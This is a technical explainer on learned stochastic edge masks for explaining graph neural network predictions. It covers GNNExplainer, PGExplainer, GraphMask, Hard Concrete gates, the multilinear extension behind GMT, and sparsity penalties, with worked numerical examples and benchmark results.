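# Learned stochastic masks for explaining graph neural network predictions

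## What a graph neural network computes and what counts as an explanation of its output

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other fields use them for recommendation, traffic forecasting and fraud detection. The output is often a class label. The network computes it by mixing information from many nodes, so users can't tell from the label alone which nodes or edges mattered.

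One family of methods gives that indication with a mask, which has one number for each edge, node or message that determines how much of it the network receives. Training adjusts the mask to keep the network's output the same, with a penalty that increases with how much the mask keeps. The part of the graph that the mask keeps is the explanatory subgraph, which the user reads as the explanation. The mask is stochastic when each number is the probability that a random on/off switch is on.

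### Graphs and message passing

An adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges of a graph, with a 1 in row $u$ and column $v$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and a 0 otherwise. Each node also carries a feature vector, a list of numbers such as a code for the atom's element. A GNN starts from these vectors and revises them layer by layer. At layer $k$ it computes a message along every edge, then combines the messages that arrive at each node. In notation close to that of Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, the two steps are

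$$m_{u,v}^{(k)} = \mathrm{MSG}^{(k)}\left(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, r_{u,v}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGG}^{(k)}\left(\{m_{u,v}^{(k)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $r_{u,v}$ is the type of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The aggregation is usually a sum, a mean or a maximum, because neighbours come in no particular order. Many networks add a third step that combines the aggregated message with the node's own previous vector.

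One layer is easy to compute by hand. Take four nodes $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ with the single-number features 1, 0, 2 and 5, and the edges a–b, a–c, b–c and c–d. The graph isomorphism network, a standard design that Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, sets out among others, adds the neighbours' vectors to a scaled copy of the node's own and passes the sum through a small neural network. With the scale at 1 and the small network left out, the layer gives:

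| Node | Own value | Messages received | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 from b, 2 from c | 3 |
| b | 0 | 1 from a, 2 from c | 3 |
| c | 2 | 1 from a, 0 from b, 5 from d | 8 |
| d | 5 | 2 from c | 7 |

After one layer a node's value depends on its direct neighbours, after two layers on their neighbours as well, and so on.

In node classification, the network uses each node's final vector to assign that node a label, such as the role of a member in a social network. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) notes that only the part of the graph within reach of the layers can affect this label, so an explanation can leave out the rest. In graph classification, the whole graph gets one label, such as toxic or harmless. The network first combines all the node vectors into one, a step called the readout. A sum readout on the four-node graph gives 3 + 3 + 8 + 7 = 21. Because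 the readout includes every node, the explanation of a graph label can consist of disconnected pieces.

### The search for a small subgraph

Schlichtkrull and colleagues frame the explanation problem as finding the subgraph with the fewest edges on which the network still gives approximately its original output. Suppose the toy network above predicts "class 1" whenever the readout exceeds 12. If we keep all four nodes and remove only edges, the readout is 8 plus a contribution from each remaining edge: 1 from a–b, 3 from a–c, 2 from b–c and 7 from c–d. The four edges have 16 subsets, few enough to check them all. Ten of them preserve the label, and the smallest is c–d alone, with a readout of 15.

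Checking every subset of edges quickly becomes infeasible as a graph grows. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* that a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidate subgraphs. An average molecule in their test data has roughly 30 bonds, and a graph with 30 edges has about 1.07 billion candidates. At a thousand network runs per second, checking them all would take about twelve days. Schlichtkrull and colleagues make a separate choice for each edge at each layer, which raises the count for the same molecule to $2^{90}$, about $10^{27}$, in a three-layer network.

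Deleting edges one at a time takes less computation, though still a lot on large graphs, and it can miss edges that matter. In the toy graph, deleting c–d lowers the readout from 21 to 14, and deleting any other edge lowers it less, so no single deletion changes the label. By this test all four edges look irrelevant to the label, although the network cannot predict class 1 without any of them. This problem is called saturation. The graph contains more evidence than the label requires, so removing any one piece leaves the label unchanged.

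Mask methods replace the search with optimisation. Ying and colleagues give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps in the direction that most reduces the training loss. Luo and colleagues give each edge its own Bernoulli gate, a random switch that is 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and train the probabilities. Both methods adjust $M$ numbers instead of searching through $2^M$ candidates, but neither is guaranteed to find the smallest subgraph. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, and rely on experiments in which the procedure often found good explanations anyway.

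### Sufficient, necessary, faithful and plausible

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms attached to a nitro group, which is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Suppose a network labels nitrobenzene mutagenic, meaning likely to cause genetic mutations, and we know that the network applies this label whenever it detects a complete nitro group.

A subgraph is sufficient if the output stays the same when everything else changes. The nitro group is sufficient because, under this rule, removing some or all of the ring would not affect the label. A subgraph is necessary if the output changes when the subgraph is altered. The nitro group is also necessary, since removing an oxygen flips the label. Sufficiency alone does not make a subgraph a good explanation, since the whole molecule is trivially sufficient and explains nothing. A subgraph can also be necessary without being sufficient.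 For example, a single nitrogen–oxygen bond is necessary but cannot produce the label alone.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, write both conditions for an edge mask $M$ (they mask node features too, left out here). With $\hat{y}$ for the original label, $P(c \mid \cdot)$ for the probability that the network gives class $c$, and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, they are

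$$\arg\max_c P(c \mid A \odot M) = \hat{y} \quad \text{(sufficient)}, \qquad \arg\max_c P(c \mid A - A \odot M) \neq \hat{y} \quad \text{(necessary)}$$

The first condition, sufficiency, is tested by keeping only the explanation, and the second, necessity, by removing the explanation from the graph. In their illustration, a search for sufficiency alone returns the nitrobenzene structure plus superfluous edges from other carbon rings. A search for necessity alone returns three edges, whose removal breaks the structure but which are too few to identify it.

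A faithful explanation shows what the network used, which for the network above is the nitro group. A plausible explanation matches what people expect, whether or not the network used it. Suppose a second network has learned a cruder rule and labels any molecule with a nitrogen atom mutagenic. It gives nitrobenzene the same label as the first network does. A chemist would find the nitro group a convincing explanation, but the second network did not use the oxygens. The faithful explanation is the nitrogen atom alone, which would look wrong to the chemist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats convincing people and being correct as separate criteria. The difference matters in practice because most benchmarks come with an expected pattern, and, as *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) observes, a network may predict on an entirely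 different basis.

### When the smallest subgraph is not what the network used

When the first network receives a molecule with two nitro groups, either group is enough for the label, so the smallest label-preserving subgraph contains only one. Deleting that group doesn't change the label, because the other still triggers the rule. The explanation is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the choice between the two groups is arbitrary.

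Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove this in general terms in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. They define a trivial explanation as a subgraph that keeps the label when no smaller subgraph does. For the rule "the graph contains an edge", any single edge is a trivial explanation. If the graph has other edges, altering that one edge never changes the label, so the subgraph scores zero on their measure of faithfulness, which requires both sufficiency and necessity.

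They also show that different rules can have the same trivial explanations, which is, if anything, a bigger problem. For example, on every graph that satisfies both "the graph contains an edge" and "every node has an edge", the trivial explanations for the two rules are the same single edges, so a user cannot tell from them which rule the classifier follows. Explanations of negative answers can also fail to show the reason for the answer. A graph of three nodes with one edge between two of them fails the second rule because the third node is isolated, but any one of the three nodes, taken alone, also fails it and is an equally small explanation.

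Preferring the smallest subgraph is defensible when the label depends on whether a pattern is present, as it plausibly does in many chemical tasks. Azzolin and colleagues show that, in such tasks, a smallest subgraph that produces a positive answer still produces it however much of the original graph is added back. That subgraph can therefore be trusted as a sufficient cause of the answer, though it may not be the only one. When the label depends on a property of the whole graph, the smallest subgraph may not even be sufficient.

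The four-node example shows a related problem. The toy network adds up contributions from all four edges, but the search returns only c–d. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. A search fitted to one known prediction finds a smaller subgraph that would have given the same output, although the network relied on more of the graph.

The pattern planted in a benchmark as the expected answer may be larger than the network needs. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) examined a popular test in which the expected answer is a five-node "house", a square with a triangle on top. The house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. An explainer that returns only the triangle may therefore be right about the network and still score lower. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) uses the term "redundant evidence"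 for the same problem, in which a graph has several valid explanations but the benchmark accepts only one.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Much of the work on masks uses three quantities from information theory, here in bits (logarithms to base 2).

The entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$ measures how uncertain a random outcome $Y$ is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

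Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a subgraph $S$ and a class $Y$, it is $I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$, where $H(Y \mid S)$ is the entropy of $Y$ that remains once $S$ is known. If two classes are equally common, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If every subgraph then leaves the odds at nine to one for one class or the other, $H(Y \mid S)$ is about 0.47 bits and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

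The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $P$ is from a reference distribution $Q$: $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. It is zero when the two are equal. For a switch that is on with probability 0.9 under $P$ and 0.7 under $Q$, it is 0.17 bits.

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph, within a size limit, that has the most mutual information with the prediction. The trained network is fixed, so the prediction's entropy $H(Y)$ is constant, and maximising mutual information means making the network as certain as possible when it receives only the subgraph. The network could become certain of the wrong class, so to explain a particular label they instead minimise the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency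 of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) identifies this objective with sufficiency. The objective does not test what happens when the subgraph is removed.

### Two ways to obtain a mask

A post-hoc explainer holds a trained network's weights fixed and fits a mask to its predictions. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual loop, in which the explainer generates a mask, combines it with the input graph, runs the trained network on the result, and revises the mask according to how close the new prediction is to the original.

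A self-explaining GNN has two components that are trained together. The extractor computes gate probabilities from the input graph and selects a subgraph, and the classifier predicts the label from that subgraph. The explanation is therefore a step in computing the label. Azzolin and colleagues write this computation as $g(G) = f(q(G))$, where $q$ is the extractor and $f$ is the classifier.

### The recurring test data

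Four datasets for graph classification recur throughout this work, each with an expected explanation to compare masks against.

Luo and colleagues built BA-2Motifs from Barabási–Albert random graphs, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges. Each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle, and this motif determines its class. Their table lists 1,000 graphs, with an average of 25 nodes each, but their text gives 800. The two motifs are similar, since a house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists another problem among the pitfalls of synthetic benchmarks, which is that a network could treat one class as the default and detect only features of the other. The planted motif would then not explain the network's output for graphs of the default class.

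Mutag contains 4,337 molecules labeled for their mutagenic effect on a bacterium. Ying and colleagues counted their method as successful when it highlighted carbon rings along with the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂. Luo and colleagues later observed that carbon rings occur in both classes, kept only the two groups as the expected explanation, and treated highlighted rings as a mistake. The name is also ambiguous. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) lists MUTAG and Mutagenicity as two separate datasets, so scores on "Mutag" are comparable only if the molecules are the same.

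MNIST-75sp is a dataset of handwritten digit images converted into graphs. Each node is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels, and edges depend on the distance between patch centres. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) takes the nodes with nonzero pixel values, in effect the pen stroke, as the expected explanation. The size of this explanation varies from digit to digit, so the dataset is useful for testing methods that assume a fixed size.

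The Spurious-Motif dataset is designed to include a misleading clue. Each graph joins a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel) to a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane shape), and only the motif determines the graph's class, out of three. In the training data, each motif appears on its own matching base with probability $b$ and on each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. At $b = 1/3$ the base carries no information about the class, while at $b = 0.9$ a network could reach 90% training accuracy from the base alone. The test data pair bases and motifs at random. Miao and colleagues found that a plain graph isomorphism network reached a test accuracy of only 39.9% at $b = 0.5$ and 38.6% at $b = 0.9$, where guessing gives 33%. If a mask recovers the motif for a network this inaccurate, the explanation is plausible, but the match is poor evidence that the network used the motif.

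## Turning a keep-or-drop choice into something that can be trained

Gradient descent can adjust a trainable number only if changing it slightly changes the loss, which means the loss must have a slope. An on/off gate has no useful slope. Suppose each edge has a trainable score, and its gate is 1 when the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. In the four-node network of the previous section, with c–d as the only remaining edge, the readout is 15 for every positive score of c–d and 8 for every negative one. The slope is therefore zero except at a score of exactly zero, where the readout jumps and the slope is undefined. A penalty on the number of kept edges doesn't help, because that number is also constant between jumps.

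A Bernoulli gate removes the jump between keeping and dropping, because the trainable number is the probability $p$ that the gate is on. Suppose the loss is $(z-0.4)^2$, where $z$ is 1 when one gate is on and 0 when it is off, and the other gates stay fixed. The loss is 0.36 with the gate on and 0.16 with it off, so the expected loss is $0.36p + 0.16(1-p) = 0.16 + 0.2p$. Its slope in $p$ is 0.2 everywhere, so gradient descent lowers $p$ until the gate is off, which is the choice with the lower loss.

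With $M$ gates, computing the expected loss exactly requires summing over all $2^M$ subsets of edges, and masks were meant to avoid that search. Training therefore estimates the slope of the expected loss from a few random draws. An estimator is biased if its estimates do not average to the true slope, and it has high variance if they scatter widely around their average.

### Estimating the slope from on/off draws

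The score-function estimator, usually called REINFORCE, uses the identity

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,\mathbb{E}[L(z)] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(z)\,\frac{d \log P(z)}{dp}\right]$$

The estimator uses only the value of the loss at each draw, so it works even though the gate jumps between off and on. The derivative on the right is $1/p$ when the gate is on and $-1/(1-p)$ when it is off. At $p = 0.2$ in the example, the estimate is $0.36/0.2 = 1.8$ with the gate on and $-0.16/0.8 = -0.2$ with it off. The gate is on with probability 0.2, so the estimates average exactly 0.2, the true slope, and the estimator is unbiased. But on average four in five estimates have the wrong sign, and their standard deviation is 0.8, four times the slope. Adding gates makes the estimates noisier, because the estimator multiplies every gate's term by the whole loss, which depends on all the gates.

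Subtracting a constant from the loss leaves the average estimate unchanged and can reduce the scatter. Here, subtracting 0.32 makes every draw give exactly 0.2. But finding that constant requires the loss both with and without the edge, which takes an extra run of the network. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) criticize such corrections in general for needing auxiliary models or several evaluations of the network.

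A straight-through estimator needs only one run. It computes the output with the on/off gate, then computes the slope as if the gate had been the probability $p$. In the example, the slope of $(z-0.4)^2$ is 1.2 at $z = 1$ and −0.8 at $z = 0$, which averages to $2p - 0.8$. At $p = 0.2$ this is −0.4, but the true slope is +0.2. Training would settle at $p = 0.4$, even though a closed gate ($p = 0$) has the lowest loss. The method often works, but averaging over more draws does not remove this error.

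### The Concrete and Hard Concrete distributions

The binary Concrete distribution, the two-outcome case of the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, replaces the on/off gate with a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to one end. Sampling starts with a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

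The trainable parameter is $\log\alpha$, and a higher value pushes the gate $s$ towards 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how close the sampled values of $s$ are to 0 or 1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $s$ becomes a Bernoulli gate that is on with probability $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. All the randomness comes from $u$, which does not depend on $\log\alpha$, so for any fixed $u$ the gate has a derivative with respect to $\log\alpha$, equal to $s(1-s)/\beta$. Separating the randomness from the trainable parameter in this way is called the reparameterisation trick.

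The resulting estimates are unbiased for the loss with soft gates, which is what Schlichtkrull and colleagues mean when they call their own relaxation unbiased, but they are biased for the loss with on/off gates. In the running example, the loss is zero when a soft gate is 0.4, so training may favour a half-open gate that no actual subgraph can match. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but increases the variance. At $s = 0.5$, the slope is 0.375 at a temperature of 2/3 and 25 at a temperature of 0.01. At the lower temperature, nearly all draws lie so close to 0 or 1 that their slope is almost zero, so training depends on rare, very large steps.

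A Concrete gate also never reaches exactly 0, so every edge always passes on some fraction of its message. Louizos and colleagues designed the Hard Concrete distribution to fix this. Their purpose was to prune the weights of image classifiers, and the method carries over to edges unchanged. It adds two steps after the sigmoid. The first stretches the interval from (0, 1) to $(\gamma, \zeta)$, which they set to (−0.1, 1.1), and the second clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

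$$\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

With their temperature of 2/3 and $\log\alpha = 0$, four values of $u$ give:

| $u$ | After the sigmoid | After stretching | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1 |

At this setting the gate is exactly 0 in about 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and in between otherwise. The clipped draws have no slope, so about a third of the draws provide no training information about how the edge affects the prediction. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They argue that it is tolerable because the noise can make a gate that is 0 in one draw positive in the next, so the average gate still changes gradually with $\log\alpha$. Their procedure worked even with a single draw of the gates for each batch of training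 data, despite the extra variance. On handwritten digits it pruned a small network's layers from 784, 300 and 100 units to 219, 214 and 100, with 1.4% test error, compared with 1.8% for three earlier pruning methods.

### The probability that a gate is not zero

The stretched value is positive when $s$ exceeds $-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$, which is 1/12 for the interval above. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into a condition on the noise:

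$$\log u - \log(1-u) > \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \log\alpha$$

The left side follows a logistic distribution, which exceeds any number $t$ with probability $\sigma(-t)$. Therefore

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

At a temperature of 2/3, the second term is $\frac{2}{3}\log\frac{1}{11} \approx -1.60$. The probability is $\sigma(1.60) \approx 0.83$ for $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\sigma(-1.40) \approx 0.20$ for $\log\alpha = -3$. The formula is smooth in $\log\alpha$, so it also provides a trainable penalty on the expected number of open gates.

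Schlichtkrull and colleagues use this probability as an edge's score in their method, GraphMask, because any non-zero gate can leak information. Multiplying a message by 0.01 weakens it but preserves its content, and a later layer can restore the message by rescaling its inputs. A small average gate value therefore doesn't prove that the network made no use of the edge.

When $\log\alpha = -3$, the choice of score affects whether an edge looks used. After training, Louizos and colleagues leave out the noise and compute the gate as $\sigma(\log\alpha)$, stretched and clipped. This gives $0.047 \times 1.2 - 0.1$, which is negative and is clipped to 0, so the edge looks unused. But the gate let part of the edge's message through in a fifth of the training draws. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that their gates ended up nearly always open or nearly always closed, in which case the noise-free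 gate and the fraction of draws with an open gate agree.

They also found that the gates must start open for training to work, so they add 2 to every $\log\alpha$ at the start and use a temperature of 1/3. *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, an implementation in the GNN library PyTorch Geometric, keeps both settings and stretches the sampled gate values to the interval (−0.2, 1.2). With these settings, a gate whose score is zero before the 2 is added is non-zero in about 93% of draws and fully open in about 80%.

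The library's scores differ from those the GraphMask paper defines. Instead of returning the non-zero probability, the library sets each noise-free gate to 1 if it lies above the midpoint between the lowest and highest gates in its layer, and to 0 otherwise. It then averages each edge's results over the layers. Whether an edge is kept in a layer therefore depends on the other edges in that layer. If all gates in a layer are fully open, none lies above the midpoint, so the code sets them all to 0. The code applies the same threshold during training with a straight-through slope, which brings back the bias that the Hard Concrete distribution was meant to avoid.

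### One weighted graph or many sampled graphs

Once training has produced keep probabilities, there are two ways to compute a prediction from them. One is to sample many subgraphs, run the network on each and average the outputs. The other is to run the network once on a weighted graph, in which each edge's message is multiplied by its keep probability. The weighted graph is the average of the sampled subgraphs, and a single run takes much less computation, but its output generally differs from the average of the outputs on the sampled subgraphs.

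Suppose an output is 1 when two edge weights sum to more than 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and both edges have a keep probability of 0.8. On the weighted graph the sum is 1.6, so the output is 1. In a sampled subgraph each weight is 0 or 1, so the output is 1 only if both edges are present. This happens with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, which is the average output. The weighted graph's output can also be lower than the average. With keep probabilities of 0.7, the weighted sum is 1.4 and the output is 0, but the average over samples is 0.49.

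Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, express the average over samples as a multilinear extension, a construction from combinatorial optimisation. For a classifier $f$, edges $E$ and keep probabilities $\alpha_e$ (here the probabilities themselves, unlike the $\alpha$ of the Concrete distribution), it is

$$F(\alpha) = \sum_{S \subseteq E} f(S) \prod_{e \in S}\alpha_e \prod_{e \notin S}(1-\alpha_e)$$

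Each term is the output on one subgraph times the probability of drawing that subgraph. "Multilinear" means that $F$ changes linearly with any one probability while the others stay the same. For the two-edge example, $F = \alpha_1\alpha_2$.

A single run on the weighted graph is certain to equal $F$ only if the classifier is linear in the edge weights. Chen and colleagues prove that even a GNN without any nonlinear functions is not linear in the edge weights once it has more than one layer. For example, a message can cross an edge in one layer and return along it in the next. If both directions share one gate with a keep probability of 0.5, the weighted graph multiplies the message by 0.5 twice, which gives 0.25. In each sampled graph, the edge is present for both crossings or for neither, so the average factor is 0.5.

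They argue that this gap damages explanations in self-explaining GNNs, including GSAT, the stochastic-attention method of Miao and colleagues. If the classifier's output on the weighted graph differs from what it would predict on the sampled subgraphs, the extractor receives the wrong training signal. To test for damage, they replace the learned edge weights with random ones that have the same mean and spread, and measure how far the predicted class probabilities move. A small movement means that the prediction barely depends on which edges the mask weights most heavily. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's predictions moved only a third to a half as much as predictions averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. The averaged predictions came from their own method, so the result compares two trained systems rather than measuring the gap alone.

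### Graph Multilinear neT

GMT-lin, one of two versions of Chen and colleagues' Graph Multilinear neT (GMT), applies the edge weights in only one layer, which removes the repeated multiplication. The output is then linear in the weights if the rest of the network is linear, though they also use GMT-lin with ordinary nonlinear networks. They tried several placements, and the first layer worked best. The remaining layers run on the whole unmasked graph, so an edge with a weight of 0 still carries messages there. A low weight in GMT-lin is therefore weak evidence that the network did not use the edge.

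GMT-sam draws several subgraphs from the keep probabilities, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. Chen and colleagues' bound on the error of this average is loose. With 100 draws, it guarantees that the average for a class is within 0.3 of the exact value with a probability of about 0.89. With 10 draws, the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.20. The typical error can be much smaller. In the two-edge example, the standard deviation of the average is 0.15 with 10 draws and 0.05 with 100. To train through the on/off draws, GMT-sam combines Concrete noise with a straight-through slope, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting gradients are biased.

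After this first stage, they freeze the extractor and train a new classifier, by default on the weighted graph. The new classifier learns to work with whatever weights the extractor assigns. Sampling is used to train the extractor, but the finished system makes each prediction in a single run, without averaging over subgraphs.

The table gives their results for how well the edge weights pick out the expected explanation, using a graph isomorphism network. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the expected explanation gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen edge outside it. It is given as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

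| Dataset | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 98.9 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| Mutag | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| MNIST-75sp | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.5$ | 74.5 | 76.1 | 85.5 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.7$ | 73.0 | 76.5 | 84.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.9$ | 65.3 | 80.6 | 73.5 |

BA-2Motifs and Mutag leave little room for improvement, so the large gains on the other datasets are more informative. Even with an AUC in the eighties, though, an explanation can still rank many irrelevant edges highly. On Spurious-Motif with $b = 0.5$, only 57% of GMT-sam's five highest-weighted edges belonged to the motif, compared with 47% for GSAT. GMT-lin, which draws no subgraphs, did better than GMT-sam at $b = 0.9$, so averaging does not fully explain the results.

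Test accuracy at $b = 0.5$ rose from 47.5% for GSAT to 60.1% for GMT-sam, but this gain depended on retraining the classifier in the second stage. With the first-stage classifier, GMT-sam reached only 46.9%. Retraining GSAT's classifier in the same way gave 46.5%, so retraining alone did not help. GMT-sam's extractor probably removed more of the misleading base graph, which helped the classifier trained afterwards.

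The best number of subgraphs to draw depends on the task. On Spurious-Motif with $b = 0.5$, the explanations improved with more draws. On BA-2Motifs, Chen and colleagues found a single draw extremely helpful, which suggests that the accuracy of the average isn't all that matters. They explain that the keep probabilities are close to random early in training, so averaging over many subgraphs spreads the training signal over nearly all of them and slows learning. Averaging can also leave every edge with the same keep probability, which satisfies the compression penalty but doesn't show which edges matter. GMT-sam took about six hours to train on MNIST-75sp, and Chen and colleagues warn that the computation it needs remains a problem for graphs with millions of nodes.

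### What independent gates cannot express

All the distributions above draw each gate independently once the probabilities are set. Suppose each of the two interchangeable nitro groups in the previous section's molecule has one gate with a keep probability of 0.5. Half of the draws keep exactly one group, a quarter keep both, and a quarter keep neither, which loses the label. The sensible description, "one or the other", requires exactly one gate to be on in every draw. Independent gates can achieve this only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0, which hides the fact that the other group would also suffice.

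Training pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1. Suppose the loss is 1 when both patterns are dropped, and the penalty is 0.1 for each pattern kept. With both probabilities at 0.5, the expected total is $0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35$. With one pattern always on and the other always off, the total is 0.1, for the same expected size. More generally, the expected loss is linear in each probability, so if the penalty is linear too, some strict on/off mask always does at least as well as any mixture. The probabilities can therefore suggest a clear preference even though the choice between the patterns depended on the starting values and the noise.

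Patterns made of several edges have the opposite problem, since their gates should switch together. In the same molecule, suppose each of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a group has its own gate, which keeps it with probability 0.5. A given group is complete in a quarter of the draws, and both groups are missing at least one bond in $0.75^2$, or 56%, of draws. Independent gates can guarantee "both bonds or neither" only if both probabilities are fixed at 1 or both at 0.

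An extractor reduces this limitation because it can give similar probabilities to the two bonds of one group. But the bonds are still drawn independently, so they are reliably kept or dropped together only when their probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Some methods work with larger pieces of the graph instead of gating each edge separately. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) searches over subgraphs and scores each one with a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a piece's contribution over different combinations of the other pieces. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* divides the graph into blocks and removes each block as a unit, so that a nitro group can count for more than the sum of its bonds. It criticises earlier explainers, including GraphMask, for testing edges one at a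 time. This criticism is not quite fair to learned masks, because their gates all vary together during training and the loss therefore reflects the joint effect of two bonds. However, the finished mask has only one number per edge, so it can't show which edges belong together.

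## Penalising what the mask keeps

A mask that keeps every edge preserves the output, so training needs a compression penalty to narrow the explanation. Some penalties count what the mask keeps, and others limit how much information the kept subgraph carries about the input graph. The two kinds of penalty can lead to quite different explanations of the same prediction.

### Adding up the gates

The simplest penalty, called L1, is the sum of all the gate values. Ying and colleagues use it in GNNExplainer together with an entropy term, which treats each gate value as a probability and adds up the entropies. With $m_e$ for the gate on edge $e$, the loss is

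$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid A \odot M) + \lambda_1 \sum_e m_e + \lambda_2 \sum_e H(m_e)$$

PGExplainer, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses the same two penalty terms.

The four-node network shows why the entropy term is needed. The network predicts class 1 when the readout exceeds 12, and the readout is 8 plus the edges' contributions, of which c–d supplies 7. If gates can take any value between 0 and 1, setting c–d to 0.58 and closing the rest gives a readout of 12.06. The prediction is still class 1, and the L1 penalty is 0.58 instead of the 1 it would be with c–d fully open. But a gate at 0.58 doesn't define a subgraph, which must either include an edge or leave it out. Such a gate has an entropy of 0.68 (using natural logarithms, as do all the figures below), while a gate at 0 or 1 has none. Opening c–d fully therefore gives the lower total penalty once $\lambda_2$ is more than about 0.62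 times $\lambda_1$.

The entropy term pushes every gate towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, regardless of what the edge contributes. It pushes a gate at 0.55 up and a gate at 0.45 down, so a small accidental difference early in training can end up looking like a firm choice. It also does nothing to shrink the explanation, since a mask that keeps every edge has zero entropy.

The two weights are hard to set. When Miao and colleagues ran GNNExplainer as a comparison, they tried size coefficients of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and picked the one whose explanations best matched the expected ones on validation data. They note that real tasks have no clear measure to tune against.

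L1 also penalises weak gates too little. A hundred gates at 0.01 have a total L1 penalty of 1, the same as a single fully open gate, although all hundred messages still get through in weakened form. The L0 penalty counts the gates that are not exactly zero, so it is 100 for the weak gates and 1 for the open gate. For strict on/off gates, the two penalties have the same expected value, because a gate that is on with probability $p$ adds $p$ to both. They differ only for soft gates, where the Hard Concrete formula for $P(z \neq 0)$ gives the expected L0 count.

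### GraphMask's count under a tolerance

A weighted sum of output error and size requires an exchange rate: how much change in the output is one edge worth? Schlichtkrull and colleagues avoid choosing that rate by hand. GraphMask minimises the expected L0 count subject to a limit on how far the output may move. The limit can't be zero, because a smooth network's output shifts at least slightly when its input does. With $D$ for the divergence between the original and masked outputs and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, the objective is

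$$\max_{\lambda \geq 0}\ \min_{\pi,\, b}\ \sum_{G} \left[\ \sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} P\left(z_{u,v}^{(k)} \neq 0\right) + \lambda\Big(D\left[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)\right] - \varepsilon\Big)\right]$$

The inner sums run over layers and edges, and the outer sum runs over the training graphs. The component that computes the gates has parameters $\pi$, and $b$ denotes the learned vectors that replace dropped messages. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the terms in the objective, and training adjusts it along with $\pi$ and $b$.

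Gradient descent on $\pi$ and $b$ lowers the bracketed expression, while gradient ascent on $\lambda$ raises it. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $D - \varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ rises when the change in the output exceeds the tolerance $\varepsilon$. This gives more weight to preserving the output, and gates reopen. When the change is within the tolerance, $\lambda$ falls and more gates close.

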